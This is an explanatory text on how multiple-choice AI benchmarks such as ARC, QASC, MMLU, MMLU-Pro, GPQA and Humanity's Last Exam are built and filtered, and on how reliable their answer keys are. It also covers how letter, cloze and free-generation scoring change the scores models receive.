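Leaving out the connecting idea makes the facts hard to find. In 96% of the questions, at least one of the two facts shares fewer than three content words with the stem and key combined. Khot and colleagues give the example "What can trigger immune response?", where the key is transplanted organs. One fact is that antigens occur on the cells of transplanted organs, and the other is that anything that triggers an immune response is an antigen. A search for "immune response" and "transplanted organs" has no reason to look for antigens,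 so Khot and colleagues searched twice:

1. The system searches with the stem and an option and keeps 20 sentences. One of them is likely to say that antigens trigger an immune response.
2. For each sentence, it notes which words are new ("antigens") and which words from the query are still missing ("transplanted organs"). It then searches for up to four sentences that contain at least one word of each kind.
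3. It discards pairs that fail to mention the stem or the option, and keeps the ten best facts from the rest, ranked by the pair's combined search score.

A single search put both facts in the top ten results for only 2.9% of questions, while the double search did so for 44.4%. After training on QASC, BERT scored 63.3% on the development questions with no retrieved text, 78.2% with the single search and 86.4% with the double search. The search method worked, but the screened questions were no longer as hard for BERT. The version of BERT that helped to screen the questions had scored only 38.7% on them, and the same kind of model had more than doubled that score before QASC was finished.

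Khot and colleagues responded by giving each question eight options. For new distractors, they took the correct answers to dissimilar questions and narrowed these to about 30 candidates per question. They trained two versions of BERT and kept the candidates that most often scored above the correct answer. Extra distractors chosen at random lowered the best development score from 86.4% to 83.3%, while those chosen to fool BERT lowered it to 72.9%. Most of the added difficulty therefore came from the choice of distractors rather than from doubling the number of options.

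A distractor that misleads BERT may look absurd to a person. One question asks what forms caverns by seeping through rock and dissolving limestone, and its options now include "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen" and "At the peak of a mountain". People scored 93% on the finished benchmark, while the best model scored 73.2% using the double search and extra training on other exam questions.

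Even in QASC, some questions don't need both facts. Khot and colleagues examined 50 of the finished questions and found that 7 needed only one fact and 4 used neither, a total of 22%. About the same share of OpenBookQA questions didn't need their book fact.

### What a filter of this kind selects

A filter that removes whatever a program gets right guarantees that the program will fail on what remains. It also drags down similar programs. Suppose that another solver makes the same choice as the filter program on a fraction s of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. After filtering, all the shared choices are wrong, so the expected accuracy is

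(1 − s)/4.

If s is 0.28, this is 18%, about what TupleInference scored on OpenBookQA. The model is crude, since a real solver can also answer some questions correctly without guessing, but it shows how a program can do worse than chance. TupleInference does so because it relies on a search much like the filter's and makes many of the same mistakes.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering out easy questions affects language models' scores. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and discards the questions that most of the classifiers get right. They filtered four benchmarks with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on every filtered version. Filtering with stronger models made the questions harder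 for all the models. On one benchmark, about whether one sentence implies another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

However, the models' ranking depended on which one had done the filtering. A model that shared its base with the filter nearly always dropped several places. The filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the extra difficulty may come from ambiguity or error. ARC has a similar risk, because if an exam's answer key is wrong, a program that picks the correct option is marked wrong, and the question can end up in the Challenge Set.

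*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering may also remove questions that test skills necessary for the task, because the filter model already has those skills. The resulting benchmark covers the weak spots of one model and may no longer represent the subject.

The remaining questions do not necessarily require reasoning. One Challenge question that Clark and colleagues print is "Which element makes up most of the air we breathe?", with carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and argon as the options. Anyone who knows that air is mostly nitrogen can answer it in one step. The solvers probably missed it because texts often mention oxygen together with breathing. Such questions are common. In the study by Boratko and colleagues, 125 of the 192 Challenge questions were labeled "basic facts" by at least one annotator, more than for any other kind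 of knowledge.

The filter tested questions only against the surface cues available to two programs in 2018. A modern language model has been trained on far more text and can use many other cues, but researchers still tend to treat the filter as proof of reasoning. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, describes the Challenge Set as "a strong discriminator of reasoning beyond surface cues" because its questions defeat simple retrieval and co-occurrence programs.

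The label "reasoning" may do little to distinguish benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label.

### How long the tests held

Scores on the Challenge Set soon rose. Zhang and colleagues reached 31.70% in 2018 by turning the question and retrieved sentences into graphs of linked concepts and training a neural network to compare them. Later that year, Musa and colleagues reported that the best system had reached 42.32%. That system used a language model trained first on general text, then on reading comprehension and science questions.

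Language models soon raised scores on the exams themselves. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes Aristo, the Allen Institute's project to build a system that passes science tests. In 2016 the best system had scored 59.3% on a grade 8 science exam. Aristo scored 91.6% on New York's grade 8 exam and more than 83% on the state's grade 12 exam. Two of its eight solvers are the search and PMI programs used to sort the ARC questions. The high scores come almost entirely from two others built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which also did best on the Challenge Set. These solvers still begin with a search, then put the retrieved sentences in front of the question and use the language model to score each option.

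Aristo's 91.6% covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the grade 8 exam, and the test had 119 of them. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues therefore checked Aristo on exams from 2017 to 2019, which they had not used to build it, and it averaged 93.3% for grade 8. They also repeated the filtering by adding four distractors chosen to fool Aristo. Even after retraining, its scores fell by about 10%, so the method still exposed weaknesses in a system that had passed the exam.

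Aristo's mistakes suggest that finding the right text was still the main problem. In a sample of 30 questions it got wrong, 17 had no retrieved sentence that supported the correct answer, and only 4 had good support that the model failed to use. When asked how long the moon takes to go around Earth, Aristo chose 365 days over 30, even though it had found several sentences giving 27.3 days. It also scored only 6% on a separate test of simple counting, which suggests that it lacked some elementary skills despite its high exam scores.

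Small models can now do well on the Challenge Set. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, answered 90.6% of 500 Challenge questions correctly without worked examples. In the same tests, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 27.4%, about the same as the programs of 2018. Phi-4-Reasoning almost certainly knows more school science than that, so the low score more likely comes from the test set-up, such as a limit on answer length or a failure to recognize the model's final choice. Qwen3-8B scored between 31.2% and 50.8% on the same questions, depending on the prompt.

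Researchers now use ARC mostly as one of several standard tests. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses both the Easy and Challenge sets to compare small models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) includes 145 Challenge questions among six tests from a public leaderboard, with 25 worked examples before each question. With only 145 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, enough to hide the difference between two good models.

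A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more often affected. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top systems also can't be told apart but score well below the ceiling. The Challenge Set began close to stagnation, with most systems scoring around 25%. Now that a small model scores about 90%, stronger ones have less than ten points in which to differ. Even on all 1,172 Challenge test questions, two models scoring around 95% must differ by almost two points before the gap is larger than chance would explain. Akhtar and colleagues also found that resistance to saturation depended on whether experts had curated the questions, not on whether the test questions were public.

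## How are expert-level benchmarks built, and how reliable are their answer keys?

As questions get harder, fewer people can check the answers, so a score depends more on where the key came from. The keys of the four hardest benchmarks in the table were produced in different ways. For MMLU, students copied existing exam questions. For MMLU-Pro, researchers removed MMLU's easy questions, added others and had a language model write more distractors. For GPQA, paid experts wrote new questions and other experts checked them. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that leading models failed and reviewers then approved.

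### Copying existing exams

Hendrycks and colleagues divided MMLU by subject and often by level. Psychology, for example, has a high school version with questions like those in Advanced Placement exams and a professional version with practice questions for the psychologist licensing exam. Every subject has at least 100 test questions.

Mechanical Turk workers with no special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, but no group of experts took the whole test. They used the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers where they had it, as for the medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess for the other subjects.

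The accuracy of MMLU's answer keys depends on the original sources and on how faithfully they were copied. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects and had 14 experts examine all 5,700. The experts checked, in order, whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. Where possible, they traced the question back to its source. The checked set is called MMLU-Redux.

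Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they sampled. Their sample gave small and large subjects the same weight, so they adjusted for subject size and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of its sampled questions and a wrong answer key in about a third. One faulty virology item presents sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

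Many errors came from copying. In college chemistry, questions that ran over several lines in the source lost their structure, so part of the stem became option A and the original option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which the students did not copy. Other errors have no known cause. In one formal logic question, the answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

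Errors like these limit how high a model can score. If 6.49% of the questions are flawed and a perfect model matches the key on a quarter of those by luck, it scores about 95%. GPT-4o scored 87.4% in 2024, and the flawed questions account for about 5 of its 12.6 missing points, so most of its mistakes must have had other causes. This weakens Wang and colleagues' suggestion that leading models had already reached the ceiling, which they based on the small gain since GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023.

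Gema and colleagues also found that removing the flawed questions changed how models ranked. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to a tie for first. However, only about 43 virology questions remained, and the ten models in this comparison got between 37 and 40 of them right, so a single question could move a model several places. The new rankings are therefore weak evidence about which model is better, though the audit is strong evidence about the answer keys.

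### Removing easy questions and adding options

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro in five steps:

1. Eight small models attempted the MMLU questions. If more than four of them answered a question correctly, it counted as too easy. This removed 5,886 questions.
2. The researchers added problems from a website for science and engineering students and from two collections of university-level problems, TheoremQA and SciBench. GPT-4-Turbo extracted short answers from the worked solutions and wrote three distractors for each new question.
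3. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six more distractors for every question, for a total of ten options.
4. Experts checked the answers. They discarded questions that needed a picture, lacked information or did not suit the multiple-choice format.
5. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for distractors that might actually be correct. Experts examined these and removed the ones that were.

The review found 844 wrong answers and 1,263 unusable questions. It also found 2,266 options that were marked wrong but were correct, 1,953 of them on questions from MMLU. The experts removed these options without replacing them, so 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options.

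The last step depends on Gemini, because the experts had no particular reason to recheck an option if Gemini failed to flag it as correct. Balepur and colleagues found that the model-written distractors lowered accuracy, as intended, but also introduced faulty options and questions with more than one right answer. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and some of that drop may come from these new errors. Still, the longer list of options separated models much better. GPT-4o beat GPT-4-Turbo by about 1 point on MMLU and by 9 points on MMLU-Pro, where it had the top score of 72.6%.

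### Paying experts to write and check

Rein and colleagues had people with a PhD, or working toward one, write GPQA's questions in their own fields of biology, physics and chemistry. Another expert in the field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and then a different expert answered the revised version. Three highly skilled people from other fields then tried the question with unrestricted access to the web.

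The experts who checked the 448 questions in the main set chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they acknowledged once they saw the explanation. The non-experts chose it 34% of the time, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

An expert who disagrees with an answer key may have made a mistake or found a bad key. The correction to 74% resolves some of these disagreements in the key's favor and leaves the others open. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) therefore describes the 74% as an estimate of the questions' objectivity. The other 26% do not necessarily have bad keys, because a chemist may not know another chemist's specialty.

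The rule for the Diamond set is stricter. A question qualifies if both experts chose the key and at most one of the three non-experts did. It also qualifies if one expert chose the key and the other missed it but could explain the mistake afterwards. This leaves 198 questions.

Requiring experts to agree with the answer key makes wrong keys rarer. As a rough estimate, if 10% of the original keys are wrong, and an expert chooses the key 70% of the time when it is right and 25% when it is wrong, experts choose the key 65.5% of the time overall, close to what Rein and colleagues observed. Two experts both choose a right key 49% of the time and a wrong one 6% of the time, so only 1.4% of the questions on which both agree with the key have wrong keys. Also requiring most non-experts to fail raises this to about 1.6%. The true figure may be higher because this calculation treats experts' mistakes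 as independent, and experts in the same field can share a misconception.

The rule also makes the human scores hard to compare with a model's. A question enters the Diamond set largely because experts got it right, so 65% understates how those experts did on that set. The 31-point gap between that figure and a model's 96% on Diamond therefore overstates the model's lead over experts.

### What "Google-proof" means

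GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, and the evidence for "Google-proof" is that non-experts scored 34%. By the formula used earlier for Gemma, that score corresponds to knowing or finding the answer to about 12% of the questions and guessing the rest. So intelligent people outside a field usually can't find the answer in half an hour, even when they can search the web.

The answer may still be on the web. An outsider may not know which term to search for, or may read the right paragraph without recognizing that it settles the question. A language model trained on textbooks in all three sciences is less likely to have these problems. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the Diamond questions as "resistant to surface-level retrieval". That is a reasonable inference from the human results, but the test did not involve an automatic search system.

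A failed half-hour search doesn't show that a question requires reasoning. The search can fail because the answer takes a long derivation, or because it depends on one obscure fact that specialists know.

Humanity's Last Exam used models with web search, including versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, to find and remove questions that were easy to look up. Some of these were replaced from a backup pool, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the two organizations behind the exam. Running models with web search is a more direct test than asking people to search, although it only covers the search systems available at the time.

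### Keeping the questions that models failed

For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors submitted questions with answers and written rationales, and several leading models attempted each question. A question with an exact answer went forward only if all the models failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes.

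As with ARC's filter, a model also "fails" when it is right and the key is wrong. Let w be the share of submitted questions with wrong keys, s the chance that the models fail a question whose key is right, and t the chance that they fail one whose key is wrong. Among the questions that pass, the share with wrong keys is

w′ = wt / (wt + (1 − w)s).

Models rarely give the same wrong answer as a mistaken key, so t is close to 1. If the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions and 5% had wrong keys, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass. They would then make up about 27% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers, more than five times their original share. Some attempts were probably repeat tries at the same question, and the 5% is only an assumption, but any filter of this kind raises the share of wrong keys.

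The effect grows as the models improve. If the models solved 95% of the correctly keyed questions, the share of wrong keys would rise from 5% before filtering to 51% after it. This filter raises the error rate because it keeps questions on which models disagree with the key, whereas GPQA Diamond's rule lowers it by keeping questions on which experts agree with the key. Reviewers then have to catch the remaining wrong keys, and five minutes is a short time to check a graduate-level answer.

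One question in Humanity's Last Exam shows how this can happen. It concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them, and asks how often the second model should accept a draft if both are the same model. In theory, the two models give every token the same probability, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when they run the same calculation in different ways. A model that gave the textbook answer would have counted as failing, which would have helped the question get into the exam.

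### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

The first widely reported audit came in July 2025 from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

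An answer that contradicts the literature may still be correct, since papers can be wrong too. The 321 questions are only about an eighth of the exam, so the rate may not hold for mathematics or history.

Phan and colleagues responded in a revision of their paper that experts in their own audits disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They added that the disagreement rate depends on the procedure, and rose from 18% to 25% in conditions closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to count, but even at 15.4%, experts disputed roughly one answer in six. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version that they continue to update.

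The most thorough audit so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Alibaba examined all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside experts judged each item's question, answer and rationale, and several leading models each attempted every question eight times. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and approved 668 questions without changes. Second, two independent expert teams proposed corrections to the flawed questions that seemed repairable, and reviewers settled on final versions that still tested the same thing. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The team labeled the other 689 uncertain.

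Fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong, because many revisions repaired only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the questions whose stem or answer they had changed. The scores below are percentages on text-only questions, averaged over five attempts.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
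|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Correcting the answer keys raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points but did not change their ranking, except to separate two models that had been tied. The wrong keys had mostly made the models look further from a perfect score than they were.

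The table also allows a rough estimate of how many questions Zhai and colleagues changed. If a model's gain comes only from the changed questions, their share of the set is its gain on the whole set divided by its gain on those questions. This gives 26% for five of the seven models, so about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change to the stem or answer. That share is closer to FutureHouse's 30% than to the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues reported, but it includes corrections to notation and wording as well as wrong keys.

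After correction, most models found the changed questions easier than the others. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them, against about 24% on the unchanged ones. This would be expected if the filter had let in ordinary questions because their answer keys were wrong. It could also mean that the reviewers, who saw the models' answers as part of the evidence, sometimes changed the key to match those answers. Zhai and colleagues say that model outputs did not replace expert judgment, but the scores can't rule out such an influence. The team also includes developers of the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max gained no more from the corrections than its rivals.

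The uncertain questions are concentrated in physics, engineering and the humanities. Among questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers in these subjects and left about two thirds or more undecided. They could usually reach a verdict in mathematics and in biology and medicine, where they judged 37% and 38% of the answers wrong, respectively. A low score on the undecided questions may reflect a weak model or a dispute among specialists.

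### HLE-Diamond and the current scores

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. It did not explain how the makers chose the questions, so despite the name, it is unclear whether each one had to pass a test of expert agreement like GPQA Diamond's.

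Claude Opus 5.5 led HLE-Diamond with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The two leaders lost most of their points on the knowledge questions. Each model answered every question once, so a score near 68% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and Opus 5.5's 4-point lead over Astra is near the limit of what chance could produce. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, the highest among models whose weights are public or due to be released.

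GPQA Diamond left the same index on September 4, 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) called it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so a better model could improve on only about seven of the 198 questions. If the earlier estimate of wrong keys is about right, three of those seven might not have a correct key. GPQA first appeared in late 2023, so its expert-written and expert-checked questions distinguished the leading models for less than three years.

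Artificial Analysis' methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. The firm still uses MMLU mainly through Global-MMLU-Lite, which it runs separately from its index. The best model on HLE-Diamond is 32 points short of a perfect score, but how much of that gap a better model could close depends on how many wrong answers the refinement left in the key.

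## How is a model's choice read and marked?

Even with a correct answer key, a score depends on how researchers decide which option a model chose. A language model produces a probability for every token that could come next, and it can write text by picking one token after another. Researchers turn this into a choice in three ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses as an example an ARC question about what Earth's core mainly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

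- In letter scoring, the prompt shows the question and the four labeled options and ends with "Answer:". A program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest.
- In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The program puts each option after "Answer:" in turn and computes how probable the model finds that text.
- In free generation, the model sees the options and writes a reply, which may include pages of reasoning. A program then extracts the letter from the reply.

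The same model can get very different scores under the three methods, and cloze scoring alone has several versions.

### The formulas for cloze scoring

An option usually consists of several tokens, t₁ to tₙ. The model's probability for the whole option a after the question q is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln P(a | q) = Σⱼ ln P(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The simplest rule picks the option with the highest sum. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so this rule favors short options. A common correction divides by the number of tokens:

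(1/n) ln P(a | q)

Some evaluation programs divide by the number of characters instead. A third rule compares the option's probability with and without the question:

ln [ P(a | q) / P(a | u) ]

Here u is a prompt without the question, such as "Answer:" alone. This is PMI, the measure used by one of ARC's two filter programs, computed from the model's probabilities instead of word counts.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question on which these rules can disagree. The question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the correct answer is "Whirlpool bath". The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

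| Option | Token probabilities | Whole option | Sum of logs | Log per token | Probability without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup | 0.002 × 0.5 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −3.45 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.0005 × 0.2 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −4.61 | 0.000002 | 50 |
| Cup | 0.002 | 0.002 | −6.21 | −6.21 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Puddle | 0.004 | 0.004 | −5.52 | −5.52 | 0.0005 | 8 |

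The summed rule picks "Puddle". The per-token rule picks "Coffee cup", because "cup" is easy to predict after "coffee" and raises the average. The ratio picks "Whirlpool bath", which the question makes 50 times more probable. Dividing by characters would also pick "Whirlpool bath", narrowly, because it is the longest option. The model's probabilities are the same under every rule, but its answer is marked correct under only some of them.

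### When correct answers compete

"Whirlpool bath" has a low probability in this example partly because the model gives more probability to other wordings of the same answer. It might give "Bathtub" a probability of 0.30 and "A bathtub" 0.15, which would mean that it had identified what the person needs, but cloze scoring ignores both phrases because neither is on the list. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so different wordings of an answer compete for probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. They report that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the list has "U.S. of A." instead.

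The scoring rules were tested on GPT-2 and GPT-3 without any worked examples. The table shows some of the results for the largest GPT-3, in percent. The second column is for a control that ignores the question and picks the option that is most probable after a stock phrase.

| Benchmark | Question ignored | Summed | Per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
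| ARC Challenge | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The ratio was the best rule on most of the benchmarks Holtzman and colleagues tried, and on OpenBookQA it beat the summed rule by 25 points. The control, which picks the option that is most probable without the question, is right only 10.6% of the time on OpenBookQA, far below the 25% expected from chance, so the correct options there tend to be unusual phrases. Dividing by the probability without the question favors such phrases, and some of the gain may come from that alone. On ARC Easy, they read the correct options and found that these are often stock phrases from science texts, so dividing removes a helpful cue.

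Reversing the items in COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects, tested whether competition was responsible. One item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the reversed version, the model assigns a probability to "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is then the same for both options, which removes the competition. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made the correct option about 55 times less probable in the original direction but made no difference in the reversed one.

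Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the simpler rules do worse. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, the summed rule scored 71.9% on the original items and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while the ratio scored 74.8% on the original items. If competition had been the main problem, removing it by reversing the items should have helped the summed rule more.

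*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when competition can affect a model's choice. It measures competition as the total probability, summed over the options, that goes to other wordings of the same idea. These wordings cannot change the choice if the probability of everything outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the invented example, the four options together have less than 1% of the probability and the gap is 0.002, so other wordings could easily decide the result. If a few worked examples in the prompt instead led the model to put 95% of its probability on the listed options, with the top two 10 points apart, the other wordings would have at most 5% and could not change the choice.

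### One model, three MMLU scores

Letter scoring avoids the problem of wording, but researchers have disagreed about how to do it. In 2023 the company Hugging Face ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to three programs that all claimed to run MMLU:

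1. The original program by MMLU's creators compares the probabilities of the four letters and ignores every other token.
2. HELM, from Stanford University, has the model generate its answer, which must be the correct letter. If the most probable next token is some other word, the model gets no point, even if the correct letter ranks above the other three.
3. The Harness, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the letter and the full text of each option, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". Unlike in cloze scoring, the model also saw all the options in the prompt.

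The prompts also differed slightly. For example, one had no line naming the subject, and another added the word "Choices". All three included five worked examples.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

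LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower on the Harness than on the other two programs. It led Falcon-40B by 7 to 8 points on those two, but Falcon-40B came first on the Harness. The long options are a likely reason, since a summed score penalizes every extra token, even when the model is only copying text from the prompt. The weakest models show the opposite pattern. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored close to chance with letters and 7 or 8 points higher with the full text.

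EleutherAI's community later changed the Harness to match the original program. Even with standard software, published scores were not comparable, because companies could still choose their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes model makers for continuing to report MMLU scores from non-standard prompting, and gives Google's Gemini Ultra as an example.

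### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

GPT-NeoX-20B's scores suggest that it had learned some answers that it could not give as letters. To answer with a letter, a model has to choose the option that fits, find that option's label, and produce the label instead of the text. Researchers call this linking of label and content "symbol binding". A model without this skill may have learned the answer to the question about Earth's core (mostly iron) and still give A the highest probability on almost every question. It would then score about 25%, the same as random guessing.

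Text written by people rarely calls for a bare letter as an answer, so a model has to learn to answer this way from exam-like pages in its training data. Gu and colleagues observed this in OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute, by testing it on MMLU at several points during training. At first, its letter scores were at chance, while its cloze scores rose steadily. The letter scores began to rise after about 400 billion tokens of training, and by the end they were well above the cloze scores, which had leveled off.

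The same split appeared among 15 finished models. On the ARC Challenge Set, the weakest eight were near chance with letters but above it with cloze scoring. The stronger models did much better with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. A strong model benefits from seeing the options together because it can compare them and doesn't need to predict the examiner's wording. Cloze scoring also can't handle an option such as "none of the above", which means nothing without the rest of the list.

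A weak model may therefore get a low letter score because it lacks the knowledge or because it cannot handle the format. Adding questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four listed words is "iron", can separate the two causes. A model that fails these questions too has a problem with the format.

### A standard for scoring

ARC Challenge scores were as inconsistent as MMLU's. Published figures for Llama 2 13B ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's report. Both called the test "25-shot ARC-Challenge", meaning that the prompt included 25 worked examples, but Hugging Face used cloze scoring and Meta scored the answer letters. The two models looked about equal on the leaderboard, but Meta's figures put them 11 points apart.

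Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES, a standard that fixes the exact prompt for each of ten benchmarks, including five hand-picked worked examples whose correct letters are spread fairly evenly. It also fixes the version of cloze scoring. For ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA it uses the ratio, which was the best version on OpenBookQA for all 15 models. For MMLU and ARC Easy it divides by the number of characters. OLMES also specifies a space before each letter in the list of options, because many models use different tokens for "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space.

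OLMES's most important rule is to run both letter and cloze scoring and report the better result. This is fair to weak models, but it means two scores in the same column can come from different tests. Llama 2 7B gets 54.2% on the Challenge Set by cloze scoring, and Llama 2 13B gets 67.3% by letters. Some of that 13-point gap reflects the larger model's ability to use letters, a useful skill that has little to do with science. OLMES also covers only base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots.

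The scoring method also affects conclusions about what models can do. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) argues that scoring each option separately made several benchmarks look harder than they are and suggested reasoning deficits that models did not have. It reports that models exceed human performance on OpenBookQA when scored with a better method. The OLMES figures are consistent with this, as Llama 3 70B scores 93.4% on that benchmark, compared with a human estimate of about 92%.

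### Extracting a letter from a long answer

Letter and cloze scoring both use the model's probabilities right after the question, which doesn't suit reasoning models because they write out a chain of steps before they answer. Aguirre and colleagues point out that this scoring leaves the model no chance to reason or use tools, and that some companies don't give outsiders access to the probabilities. Testers therefore let these models write freely and extract the answer afterwards.

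A program usually finds the model's choice with a regular expression, a text pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Artificial Analysis lists one in its methodology for GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Such patterns can pick out the wrong letter or find none. If the reply ends "The answer is B, because A ignores friction", a program that takes the last capital letter standing alone records A. A program that looks for "Answer: B" finds nothing in "I would go with the second option". Sometimes the reply contains no answer because the model reached its length limit while still reasoning.

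Extraction failures can change scores by more than the differences between models. If extraction fails on a random 5% of replies and the tester counts those as wrong, a model that is right 96% of the time scores 91.2%. If the tester gives those replies a random letter instead, the model scores 92.5% on four-option questions. Reasoning models may also fail more often on hard questions, where they write more, which would lower their scores on the questions meant to separate models. Phi-4-Reasoning's near-chance score on ARC is a likely example. Scores are often published without the share of unreadable replies, so readers can't tell how large the effect is.

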